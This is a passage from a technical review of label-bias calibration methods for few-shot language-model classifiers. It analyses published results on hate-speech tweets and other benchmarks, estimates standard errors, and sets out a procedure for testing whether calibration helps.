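Fei and colleagues conclude that DC benefits instruction-tuned models and works in conjunction with task instructions. They argue that DC lets GPT-3 make better use of the instruction, and the scores support this. They also correctly point out that DC still improved text-davinci-002's score when the prompt had an instruction, while CC lowered it. But they don't compare that model's two DC scores. With DC applied, adding the instruction lowered its score by 3.8 points. The two techniques therefore worked together on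 GPT-3 but partly replaced each other on text-davinci-002.

### Possible explanations

Fei and colleagues did not test why the two models differed, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

**GPT-3's bias may have hidden the instruction's benefit.** Suppose that without the instruction, GPT-3 gives two neutral tweets probabilities of 0.85 and 0.93 for "hate", and two hateful ones 0.90 and 0.96. With the instruction, the neutral tweets get 0.85 and 0.88 and the hateful ones 0.93 and 0.97. Both hateful tweets now rank above both neutral ones, but the uncalibrated classifier calls all four hateful with or without the instruction, because every probability is above 0.5. If calibration moves the cut-off to 0.89, the classifier gets three right without the instruction and all four with it. This would explain why the instruction added almost nothing to GPT-3's uncalibrated score but 6.8 points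 to its DC score.

The instruction may have reduced text-davinci-002's bias directly, since the model had been tuned to follow requests and the instruction specified when to answer "neutral". That would raise the uncalibrated score and leave less bias for DC to remove. But if that were the only effect, the DC score should have stayed near 71.9. The drop to 68.1 suggests that the instruction either made the model worse at separating the tweets by label or made DC's estimate of the label prior less accurate.

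**Dummy inputs may stop being content-free once there is a default label.** "N/A" is not hateful against anyone, so a model that follows the hate instruction should answer "neutral". CC would treat this correct answer as a bias towards "neutral" and compensate by favouring "hate". For example, if the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.10 for "hate", CC moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.10, and a harmless tweet that scores 0.25 is classified as hate speech. The original GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions and may have applied the hate instruction less strictly.

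This explanation fits CC's larger loss with the instruction, but not the DC result. The instruction should lower the DC score less than the CC score, because random words taken from the tweets still include insults. Yet it lowered the DC score by 3.8 points and the CC score by only 0.6. The CC score was already low without the instruction, so it may have had less room to fall.

**Nonsense text may confuse a tuned model.** Reif and Schwartz suspected this, but it can't explain the result on its own, because DC gained 13.4 points on text-davinci-002 without an instruction. The instruction would have to make the nonsense more confusing, perhaps because the prompt then looks more like the requests the model saw in training, where a real text would normally follow.

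**The model may have become overconfident.** If nearly every tweet scored below 0.01 or above 0.99, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 would change very few labels, so DC could not gain much. Instruction-tuned models are often overconfident, but text-davinci-002 received both kinds of prompt, so the instruction itself would have to make it more confident. CC's 7.4-point loss also shows that calibration could still change many labels, which is possible with such extreme scores only if CC's estimated prior was extreme too.

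CC can do harm even without instruction tuning. On the same tweets, Fei and colleagues also tried prompts with no examples and no instruction. CC lowered GPT-3's average from 51.5 to 36.2 and the smaller base model GPT-J's from 56.0 to 30.9. These losses are larger than any on text-davinci-002. "N/A" can therefore be a poor guide to a base model's bias on tweets.

### How strong the evidence is

The choice of tasks favours DC, because Fei and colleagues picked these three for GPT-J's large domain-label bias on them, which DC is designed to correct. Base models tend to be biased on the same datasets, though choosing tasks by GPT-3's or text-davinci-002's own results would have been worse. In their separate GPT-3 results on 12 datasets, DC gained an average of 15.9 points on the three tweet tasks and 4.9 on the other nine. The gains in the main table are therefore probably much too high as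 estimates for film reviews or news topics.

The three tasks all use tweets, two classes and "neutral" as the default label, so they provide less independent evidence than three unrelated tasks would. Each had only one instruction, and a different wording might have given a different result. The hate instruction specifies which groups count, while the other two add no such detail, so there is no reason to expect all three instructions to have the same effect.

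Fei and colleagues report only averages for this experiment. The 3.8-point fall on text-davinci-002 could mean a small drop on every task, or a drop of 11.4 points on one and no change on the others. For GPT-3 without an instruction, they do give separate results elsewhere, with the standard deviation over the five draws in brackets:

| Task | Uncalibrated | CC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 36.8 (4.7) | 49.5 (7.6) | 59.0 (4.1) |
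| Irony | 42.7 (14.1) | 37.5 (10.6) | 62.7 (7.6) |
| Offensive language | 59.3 (6.1) | 60.5 (3.6) | 64.8 (1.9) |

DC gained at least 20 points on hate and irony but only 5.5 on offensive language. CC helped on hate but hurt on irony, a difference that its small average gain doesn't show.

These scores average 46.3, 49.2 and 62.2, but the averages in the main table are 47.4, 49.8 and 61.8. Fei and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The average CC score for GPT-J also differs, from 48.4 in one of their tables to 45.9 when calculated from another. Differences of a point or two are therefore too small to interpret. These include the 0.3 points that uncalibrated GPT-3 gained with the instruction and the 1.2 points that text-davinci-002 lost with CC.

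The standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how much the averages depend on which examples were drawn. For three tasks with standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃ over five draws, the standard error of the average is

**standard error = ⅓ × √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) / 5)**

This gives 2.4 points for the uncalibrated average, 2.0 for CC and 1.3 for DC. The next table assumes that text-davinci-002 varied as much as GPT-3 and that all the scores are independent, so the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.

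| Result | Size | Rough standard error | Size / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC's gain on text-davinci-002, no instruction | 13.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| DC's gain on text-davinci-002, with instruction | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Fall in text-davinci-002's DC score after adding the instruction | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| CC's loss on text-davinci-002, with instruction | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Fall in DC's gain on text-davinci-002 after adding the instruction | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
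| Difference between the two models' interactions for DC | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

DC's large gain without an instruction is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fei and colleagues call DC's 4.0-point improvement with the instruction significant, but they report no test for it, and it is not much larger than the error. The fall from 71.9 to 68.1 is also uncertain. The evidence that the instruction affected the two models differently is stronger, but this comparison was chosen after seeing the scores, which makes a large difference easier to find.

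The true errors are probably smaller than these. According to the description of their published code, a single run reports the uncalibrated, CC and DC results together, so all three scores come from the same examples and tweets, and some of the random variation cancels out when they are compared. Tuned models also tend to vary less with the choice of examples. But the estimate covers only the draw of examples, not how the results would change with other tasks, instructions or another sample of 500 tweets.

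The experiment could not show that instruction tuning caused the difference between the models, however precise its results, because text-davinci-002 also had a different base model and training text.

Nobody can rerun the experiment to settle this, because OpenAI has retired both models, along with code-davinci-002. But the published code saves each run's raw predictions and estimated priors. If the files from 2023 still exist, Fei and colleagues could publish the results for each task, calculate the actual errors and check whether the instruction distorted the priors.

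### Separating the factors on open models

Later tests on open models cover only part of the question. Reif and Schwartz compared base and tuned models, but all their prompts contained an instruction. Bhatt and Ivanova tested prompts with and without an instruction, but all their prompts with examples included one. Neither study can show how adding an instruction to a few-shot prompt changes the gain from calibration.

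An open model with published checkpoints, the saved versions from different stages of its training, would allow a better test. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, together with the training data and the checkpoints from every stage. A researcher could change one factor at a time:

| Factor | Keep the same | Compare |
|---|---|---|
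| Task instruction | model, examples and tweets | no instruction, several paraphrases, and an irrelevant sentence of similar length |
| Default label | model, examples and tweets | an instruction that makes "neutral" the default, and one that describes both classes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | prompt and tweets | the base model and its fine-tuned checkpoint |
| Later training | prompt and tweets | the fine-tuned checkpoint and the final model |
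| Type of task | model and form of instruction | tasks with high and low domain-label bias |

To repeat the central comparison, the researcher would run the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoint with and without the instruction, then calculate the interaction for each model. If the interaction is positive for the base model and negative for the fine-tuned one, supervised fine-tuning is enough to produce the 2023 pattern. If it is positive for both, something else about text-davinci-002, or chance, more likely caused the pattern.

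Ettinger and colleagues deliberately trained Olmo 3's base model on some instruction data during midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that comes before any fine-tuning. The base model may therefore already respond to instructions somewhat as a tuned model does, which would make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller. They also released the fine-tuning data and the checkpoints from before midtraining, so a researcher with enough computing power could fine-tune one of those checkpoints instead.

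Laubrock has used a similar design for other judgments, such as whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock gave each base model and its trained versions the same plain prompt, because using a chat template only for the tuned model would have mixed the effect of training with the effect of format. In the two models that Laubrock followed stage by stage, the change in the answers came during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned checkpoint is therefore the most useful one to test, and its training is also the closest match to how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002. Laubrock also excluded conditions in which a model gave the two permitted answers less than 30% of its probability. The same check would be sensible here, because base models can put most of their probability on words that are not labels.

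The test should also separate a model's ability to order the tweets from its label bias. The AUC is a suitable measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful tweet gets a higher "hate" score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. Calibrating a two-class prompt does not change the AUC. If adding the instruction lowers a tuned model's AUC, the instruction has made the model worse at the task. If the AUC stays the same while the DC score falls, the problem is the estimated prior.

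Neither outcome is safe to assume, because Laubrock found that further training usually made models worse at separating human from AI texts but made several of them better at recognising whether negated statements were true. To check the priors directly, a researcher could compare the average "hate" probability on "N/A", on random words and on equal numbers of hateful and neutral tweets. If the default label misleads CC, the instruction should lower the probability on "N/A" much more than on the real tweets.

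Detecting a difference as small as 3.8 points would require more than five sets of examples. With 20 sets, the standard error of the DC average would fall from about 1.3 to 0.7 points. Using the same sets and tweets in every condition would reduce the noise further. The published code already runs on open models, so a researcher would mainly have to add the instructions and save the results for each task.

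## When calibration lowers accuracy

Calibration lowers accuracy when it moves a classifier's cut-off to a worse place. Suppose a model gives five tweets probabilities of 0.90, 0.75, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 for "hate", and only the first two are hateful. The default cut-off of 0.5 classifies all five correctly. If the model gives the input "N/A" a probability of 0.10 for "hate", contextual calibration (CC) moves the cut-off to 0.10, and the harmless tweets at 0.30 and 0.20 are now classified as hateful. Only three answers are correct, although any cut-off between 0.30 and 0.75 would have classified all five correctly.

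Losses like this are common, and averages can hide them. On GPT-J, for example, CC raised the average score by one point but lowered the score on 12 of the 24 datasets that Fei and colleagues used, including seven of the ten detection tasks. Domain-context calibration (DC) did not lower the score on any of them.

### Dummy inputs that carry meaning

CC assumes that a content-free input should give every label the same probability, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out. That assumption fails if the dummy input is itself evidence for one label. Calibrating with "N/A" pushed GPT-J towards "positive" on reviews, so the model must have given "negative" a higher probability for "N/A" than for a typical review, perhaps because "N/A" usually marks something missing.

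The problem is worse when a task compares two texts, because two copies of "N/A" match each other. Zhou and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S with one example per class. These are average accuracies over five sets of examples:

| Task | Uncalibrated | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Does a statement follow? (MNLI) | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
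| Does a statement follow? (CB) | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Are two questions the same? (QQP) | 63.9% | 65.6% | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

On QNLI, CC lowered accuracy by 24 points, to not far above chance. Batch calibration (BC), which uses real pairs, avoided this drop. Both dummy methods worked on film reviews, where each input has only one text to replace.

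If "N/A" scores high for "entailment", dividing by that score should make the classifier too reluctant to answer "entailment". But Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected predictions as biased toward "entailment", so the exact cause of the accuracy loss on QNLI is unclear.

The failure also depends on the model. On the larger PaLM 2-L, CC raised QNLI accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%, and DC raised it to 69.0%. BC raised it to 87.9%, so the dummy inputs used by CC and DC still captured only a small part of the bias.

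*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on three instruction-tuned models, without examples in the prompt. The 13 tasks involve comparing two texts, such as judging whether a comment supports a claim. The table gives the average change across the tasks, in points of accuracy or, for five of them, macro-F1, with the number of tasks on which the score fell in brackets.

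| Model | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +1.4 (2) | +1.4 (6) | +1.7 (1) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | +2.1 (1) | +4.9 (3) | +8.4 (0) |
| Phi-3-mini-instruct | −4.7 (9) | +2.8 (5) | +6.3 (0) |

CC and DC each made about a third of the 39 results worse. BC lowered only one result, by 0.2 points. The largest loss was on CB, where CC cut Phi-3's accuracy from 39.3% to 10.7%. Random guessing among CB's three labels would score about 33%, so CC must have moved most answers to a wrong label, probably the rarest one.

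Li and colleagues also tested Mistral and Phi-3 on film reviews and three collections of hateful or offensive posts. CC lowered seven of the eight results, by up to 3.4 points, and improved none. DC improved all eight, by up to 17.9 points for Phi-3 on tweets about immigrants and women.

In the hate-speech tasks, the model had to judge the statement "the text expresses hate speech". If "N/A" replaces only the post, "false" is the right answer, so CC may have had the same default-label problem suspected for text-davinci-002. Using random words from the posts instead of "N/A" would reduce that problem.

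A user can spot a misleading dummy input by comparing its label probabilities with the average on real texts. A large gap means that the dummy input doesn't reflect the model's bias on real texts, unless one class is much more common. The dummy input is also suspect if replacing "N/A" with an empty string or a few random words changes the label probabilities a lot.

### Dummy inputs that are unlike the training data

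A dummy input can also make calibration less accurate if it is unfamiliar to the model. Reif and Schwartz suspect this happens in instruction-tuned models, but base models may have the same problem. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) argues that they also rarely see strings such as "N/A" in pretraining. It instead has the model generate 100 new texts from the few-shot prompt and averages the label probabilities over them. Across 12 base models and 12 tasks, this raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points over the uncalibrated scores. The generated texts are more natural than "N/A" and require no unlabelled data, but producing them takes more computation.

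The evidence that unfamiliarity matters more after tuning is indirect. Leave-one-out calibration (LOOC), which uses real texts, worked better than CC and DC on tuned models. But LOOC also averages the scores by true class, and its inputs keep the meaning that shuffling destroys, so unfamiliarity may not be why CC and DC did worse. DC's gains on Phi-3 count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because nonsense text gave a useful prior there despite the tuning.

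A more direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same labelled texts, once in the original order and once with the words shuffled. If shuffling changed the average label probabilities much more in the tuned model, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation. The same comparison can also check a single classifier, though a difference could also mean that word order carries real evidence for one label.

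### Little bias left to remove

Even a good estimate of the prior has some error. A slightly wrong correction still helps when a classifier's bias is large, but it can lower accuracy when the cut-off is already close to the best one.

With two labels and equally large classes, balancing the answers can raise accuracy by no more than the share of answers it changes. Suppose a classifier answers "hate" for 54% of the texts when half are hateful. Calibration then has to change 4% of all answers from "hate" to "neutral". Accuracy rises by four percentage points if every change corrects an error, but it falls if most of the changed answers were right.

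In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, the tuned Llama3.1 8B had a bias of 0.036 on COMPS, a set of yes/no questions about the properties of everyday things, so balancing its answers could have raised its accuracy by at most 3.6 points. CC lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points, and BC and RBCorr left it unchanged.

Calibration can also create a bias. Guo and Yuan tested CC on 45 cases in which the model had collapsed onto one label and 41 in which it had not, and CC introduced a bias in two of the 41. A related method, which subtracts the score that the same text gets without any examples, did so in five of the 41 and repaired only four of the 45 collapsed cases.

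*TriCalRAG* (2026) shows the same risk in two larger tuned models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small. The models had to say whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault, and half of them did. The researchers called a set-up degenerate if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts. On balanced data, such a classifier can be at most 65% accurate. The table counts the degenerate set-ups among the eight for each kind of prompt:

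| Prompt contains | Uncalibrated | CC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Instruction and two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Instruction and the three most similar labelled extracts | 0 | 2 | 0 |

CC helped a little where the answers were lopsided. When the prompt contained similar examples, the answers were reasonably balanced without calibration, and CC made two of the eight set-ups degenerate. The comparison does not include accuracy scores for the calibrated versions, so some of the other corrections may also have lowered accuracy.

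BC's poor result on balanced data is surprising. It may occur because BC puts the cut-off at the average score, which need not split the texts in half. If 90 extracts score 0.99 for "fault" and ten score 0.09, the average is 0.90, and BC still labels 90 of the 100 as "fault". Tuned models, which Huang and colleagues found to be overconfident, could easily produce such lopsided scores.

**Some errors are not label bias.** A model may judge a pair of texts from only one of them. When Li and colleagues gave Mistral only the second statement from pairs in SciTail, a science dataset, its labels matched more than 90% of its wrong answers on the full pairs. This error varies from pair to pair, so no fixed cut-off can remove it.

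Their own method, task calibration, compares the model's score for the pair with its scores for each text alone:

**score(y) = P(y | both) × log( P(y | both)² / (P(y | first) × P(y | second)) )**

A label scores well if the two texts together support it more strongly than either does alone. The method needs two extra model calls for every pair, but it improved all 39 results on the paired tasks. On Mistral, it gained an average of 5.8 points, compared with 1.7 for BC. Much of the error that seemed to call for better calibration was therefore of a different kind.

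If the uncalibrated label counts already look plausible and calibration changes only a few answers, there may be little bias left. A small change in accuracy on a few dozen labelled texts is then mostly noise.

### Unbalanced classes

Calibration often aims for an even split between the labels, but the texts may not be evenly split. For example, a larger batch with the same scores as the five tweets at the start might contain ten hateful tweets, five at 0.90 and five at 0.75, and 90 harmless ones, 30 each at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The default cut-off classifies all 100 correctly.

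The average score in this batch is 0.2475, so BC flags the 30 harmless tweets that score 0.30. Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, and a quarter of the flagged tweets are hateful. If the batch contained 90 hateful tweets instead, the average would be about 0.76, and BC would miss the 45 hateful tweets that score 0.75.

LOOC and RBCorr avoid this error if their labelled texts represent each class well. The average "hate" score is 0.825 for the hateful tweets and 0.183 for the harmless ones. The midpoint of these averages is 0.504, which leaves every answer unchanged no matter how common hate speech is.

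*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* gives the correction that would take class sizes into account:

**corrected P(y | x) is proportional to P(y | x, C) × true share of y / prior(y)**

Here the prior is the probability the model assigns to each label before it is given a tweet. If the prior for "hateful" is 20% and 20% of tweets are hateful, the two match and no correction is needed. A method that assumes equal classes would still divide the model's probabilities by 0.20 and 0.80, which lowers the cut-off for labelling a tweet hateful from 0.5 to 0.20.

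The formula relies on the model ordering the texts well and misjudging only how common the labels are. GPT-2 XL nearly met this condition on SST-2 with four examples in the prompt. Its average AUC was usually above 0.95, while its average F1 hardly reached 0.8. However, it is hard to learn how common each label really is from a handful of examples. Two standard ways of estimating this were so unstable that the results were much worse than without calibration, so the researchers went back to assuming that the labels were equally common.

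In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2-L, BC lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. Unequal classes may be the cause, since roughly two thirds of the pairs in each dataset belong to one class. But BC improved the smaller PaLM 2-S on both tasks, so imbalance does not always outweigh the benefit of removing a large bias.

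Labelled texts can help to set the strength of the correction. Doing so raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 68.6% under ordinary BC to 74.3% on MRPC, and from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB. Accuracy fell slightly on some other tasks, including RTE, where it went from 84.1% to 82.7%.

Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, so a correction towards equal class shares harms it less than it harms accuracy, and often raises it. DC raised GPT-J's macro-F1 on all 19 of the unbalanced datasets that Fei and colleagues used, but their results don't show whether accuracy also rose. A filter that must not flag many harmless tweets could flag more of them even as its macro-F1 improves.

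The typical sign of this problem is that the predicted labels split almost evenly between classes after calibration, even though the user knows that one class is rare.

### Calibration on 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz tested CC, DC and LOOC on the 279 tasks and ten models they had used to measure label bias, with up to 16 examples in the prompt. CC brought little or no improvement and often lowered the scores of tuned models. It also substantially increased label bias in these models, by both BiasScore and RSD, and sometimes increased it in base models. This evidence is broader than the earlier result for text-davinci-002, whose scores CC lowered on three tweet tasks.

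DC did better when the prompt contained few or no examples, which is also when the uncalibrated models did worst. In tuned models with eight or more examples, it mostly failed to raise accuracy or reduce bias. The examples had already removed much, but not all, of the bias.

With 8 or 16 examples, LOOC improved tuned models considerably and beat CC and DC on performance and on both measures of bias. DC therefore cannot have failed only because the tuned models had little bias left to correct. Its estimate of the bias must also have been poor. Even after LOOC, accuracy still differed greatly between classes on some tasks.

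Reif and Schwartz also compared calibration with further training by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. For each prompt, they trained on 16 labelled examples that were not in the prompt, going through them five times. They did this only for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B because of the computation required.

LoRA improved performance in every setting and beat CC and DC by a wide margin. It lowered RSD but raised BiasScore, as instruction tuning does. With 8 or 16 examples, LOOC came close to LoRA's performance and had less bias by both measures.

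The comparison is not quite equal, since LoRA had 16 more labelled texts than LOOC. LoRA also took longer. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on all the tasks took about 18 hours, or 26 with LoRA training, while estimating the calibration priors took between half an hour and two hours. A user with one task would need far less time for either method, but LoRA would still require training and storing separate added weights for that task. A model trained this way is also no longer strictly a few-shot classifier.

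### Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning

These results suggest that tuning makes CC more likely to lower accuracy. Bhatt and Ivanova's tests of Llama3.1 8B on ten balanced datasets had different results. The table shows each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Base: CC | Base: BC | Base: RBCorr | Tuned: CC | Tuned: BC | Tuned: RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes/no | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
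| Reading (bAbI), yes/no | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Properties (COMPS), yes/no | +6.9 | +8.5 | +8.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK), yes/no | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Does a statement follow? (SNLI) | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Does a statement follow? (MNLI) | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| MMLU, humanities | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
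| MMLU, other subjects | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, social science | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| MMLU, science and maths | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Average** | **+1.4** | **+6.5** | **+7.0** | **+0.9** | **+1.3** | **+1.7** |

On the four groups of MMLU exam questions, CC lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points and the tuned model's by only 0.3 to 1.7. Calibration also helped the tuned model less. On the four yes/no tasks, CC raised average accuracy by 9.3 points for the base model and 1.7 for the tuned one, while RBCorr raised it by 14.0 and 2.1 points.

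CC's average gain on the base model is a poor guide to its effect on a particular dataset, because the average combines large gains on six datasets with large losses on four. For example, CC would have opposite effects on accuracy when sorting yes/no answers and when marking exam questions.

Bhatt and Ivanova don't explain the losses on MMLU, but the two examples in their prompt may have caused them. The correct answers to these examples were C and B. When "N/A" replaces the next question, the model has no question to answer and may repeat one of those letters. CC would then penalise B and C on real questions, where the model was not biased towards them. On the humanities questions, the base model's bias rose from 0.125 to 0.534 after CC, which means that the letters it chose too often received 53 percentage points more of the answers than they should have.

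The tuned model was less biased to begin with, but that probably isn't the only reason calibration helped it less. Its average bias was roughly half the base model's, but its average gain from RBCorr was only about a quarter as large. On SNLI, the two models were almost equally biased, yet the tuned model gained only 1.2 points from CC, compared with 11.7 for the base model. The tuned model's scores may have been closer to zero or one, in which case moving the cut-off would have changed fewer answers.

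Calibration also reduced the measured benefit of tuning. Without calibration, the tuned model's average accuracy was 7.9 points higher than the base model's. With RBCorr, the difference was about 2.5 points, and the base model was ahead on arithmetic and COMPS. Across the tasks tested, most of the advantage of tuning came from correcting errors that a better cut-off could also correct.

### Harmful, or only weaker?

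The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. Reif and Schwartz used older models and many more tasks, some of them unbalanced. Bhatt and Ivanova give full figures for only one pair of models, on balanced data. In their results, CC lowered accuracy on four datasets before tuning and five after, but the losses after tuning were much smaller.

If tuning makes a model more certain, a bad prior can barely affect its accuracy on one task and greatly reduce it on another. Suppose a tuned model gives "hate" a probability of 0.001 when the input is "N/A", so calibration moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.001. If harmless tweets score 0.0001 and hateful ones 0.999, no labels change. If the harmless tweets score 0.01 instead, they are all labelled "hate". This is only a possible explanation, since neither study reports the individual scores needed to check it.

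Results on real inputs suggest that calibration can help tuned models. BC improved 37 of the 39 results that Li and colleagues obtained on paired texts, all with tuned models, and LOOC helped where CC and DC had failed. On present evidence, tuning usually makes a good correction less useful because less bias remains and the scores are more extreme. The serious losses come mainly from priors based on dummy inputs and also occur in base models, so for a tuned classifier the choice of calibration inputs matters more than the tuning itself.

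## Deciding whether to calibrate and checking the result

The same correction can help on one dataset and do harm on another, so published averages cannot show whether a particular classifier needs calibrating. A user has to test it on labelled texts from the task:

1. Fix the instruction, the label names, the examples and their order. Each of them can change the label prior, so a test made before the last edit to the prompt is out of date.
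2. Set aside labelled texts that appear neither in the prompt nor in the data for estimating a prior.
3. Run the uncalibrated classifier and record its accuracy on each class and how often it gives each label.
4. Apply at least two methods that estimate the prior from different inputs, such as domain-context calibration (DC) and batch calibration (BC).
5. Compare all the versions on the same texts.
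6. Keep the uncalibrated classifier unless the gain is clearly larger than the noise.

Here is an invented result for 500 tweets, half of them hateful:

| | Uncalibrated | CC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets right, of 250 | 225 | 221 | 213 |
| Neutral tweets right, of 250 | 100 | 106 | 128 |
| "Hate" answers, of 500 | 375 | 365 | 335 |
| Accuracy | 65.0% | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| Errors corrected | – | 6 | 28 |
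| New errors | – | 4 | 12 |

The accuracy for each class matters because real tweets may not be evenly split, and DC's 3.2-point gain on the balanced set may not carry over to them. If 10% of the tweets are hateful and the cut-offs stay the same, the uncalibrated classifier gets 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45% right, and DC gets 54.6%. If 90% are hateful, the uncalibrated classifier gets 85% right and DC gets 81.8%.

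### Is the gain larger than the noise?

A test on a limited number of texts gives only an estimate of accuracy. Its standard error is

**standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts)**

At 65% accuracy on 500 tweets, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. If the two versions had each been tested on a different 500 tweets, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 3.0 points, so DC's gain of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance.

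Testing both versions on the same tweets is sharper. In the example, 460 of the 500 tweets get the same answer with and without DC, so it makes no difference to the comparison whether those tweets happen to be easy or hard. Only the 40 changed answers matter:

**standard error of the gain = √(c + e − (c − e)² / n) / n**

Here c is the number of corrected errors, e the number of new errors and n the number of texts. For DC, the standard error is √(40 − 16² / 500) / 500, or about 1.3 points. The gain is 2.5 times as large, above the usual threshold of two standard errors. CC's gain of 0.4 points has a standard error of 0.6, so there is no reason to use it.

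Trying several methods and keeping the best one makes that method look better than it is. With four useless methods, one will probably show a small gain by chance. A gain close to two standard errors therefore needs a second test on fresh texts. Macro-F1 has no simple formula for the standard error, but a user can draw n texts from the test set with replacement, recalculate the difference between the two versions, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the difference varies.

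Few users of few-shot classifiers have 500 labelled texts, and with 100 the standard error of a 65% accuracy is 4.8 points. They can measure the effect of calibration more precisely by running both versions first and labelling only texts on which the answers differ. Suppose DC changes the answers for 8% of 5,000 unlabelled tweets. The user picks 100 of the changed tweets at random, labels them without looking at the classifiers' answers, and finds that DC corrected 70 and introduced errors in 30. The gain in accuracy is 8% × (0.70 − 0.30) = 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. These 100 labels measure the gain more precisely than the 500 did, but they don't measure the classifier's overall accuracy.

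### Labelled texts for estimating the prior

RBCorr also needs labelled texts, though Bhatt and Ivanova found that about 100 class-balanced ones are usually enough. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the log-odds of "hate" have a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and the true cut-off is a probability of 0.907. The estimated cut-off would typically fall between about 0.86 and 0.94 with 20 texts, and between about 0.89 and 0.92 with 100. More labels could narrow that range only slightly.

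Those 100 texts cannot also serve directly as the test set. A user who has only 100 or 200 texts can divide them into five parts, estimate the correction on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat with a different test part each time until all five have been used.

Labelled texts can also help set the strength of BC's correction, where 1 applies it in full and 0 switches it off. Zhou and colleagues tried strengths between −5 and 5 and kept the one with the best accuracy on a 128-shot labelled set, which probably means 128 texts per class.

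The one-point average gain over ordinary BC came entirely from two of the 13 tasks, MRPC and CB. Accuracy rose on four other tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on five, with a slightly negative net change over these eleven tasks. The gain on CB may amount to five more correct answers, since the usual CB test set has only 56 texts. With few labels, trying a handful of strengths between 0 and 1 is safer. If the best strength in a wider search is negative, the prior points in the wrong direction and the user should estimate it from other inputs.

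### When to estimate again

A correction rarely transfers to a different prompt or model. Bhatt and Ivanova used 500 questions for each estimate in their transfer tests, so noise should have had little effect. A transfer again counts as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit.

| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 105 of 1,008 (10.4%) | −0.1 points |
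| Prompt format | 65 of 624 (10.4%) | 0.0 points |
| Dataset | 200 of 912 (21.9%) | +1.3 points |

Transfers between models also raised label bias slightly on average, even though both models always came from the same family. The three prompt formats were the question alone, with an instruction, and with an instruction and two examples. Rewording one sentence is a smaller change and may do less damage, but Bhatt and Ivanova did not test this.

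It is safest to re-estimate the prior after any change to the instruction, examples, label names or model, and when the texts start coming from a new source. A user who keeps a running average for BC has to restart it, or scores from the old prompt will distort the new prior.

### When the scores and the written answer disagree

Calibration adjusts the probabilities of the label names at the point where the answer should begin. Many applications ignore these probabilities and use the text the model generates. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the label name with the highest first-token probability may not match what it goes on to write.

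Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the disagreement in six instruction-tuned models. These are the results on MMLU's exam questions, with an instruction to give only a single letter and no examples:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
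| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

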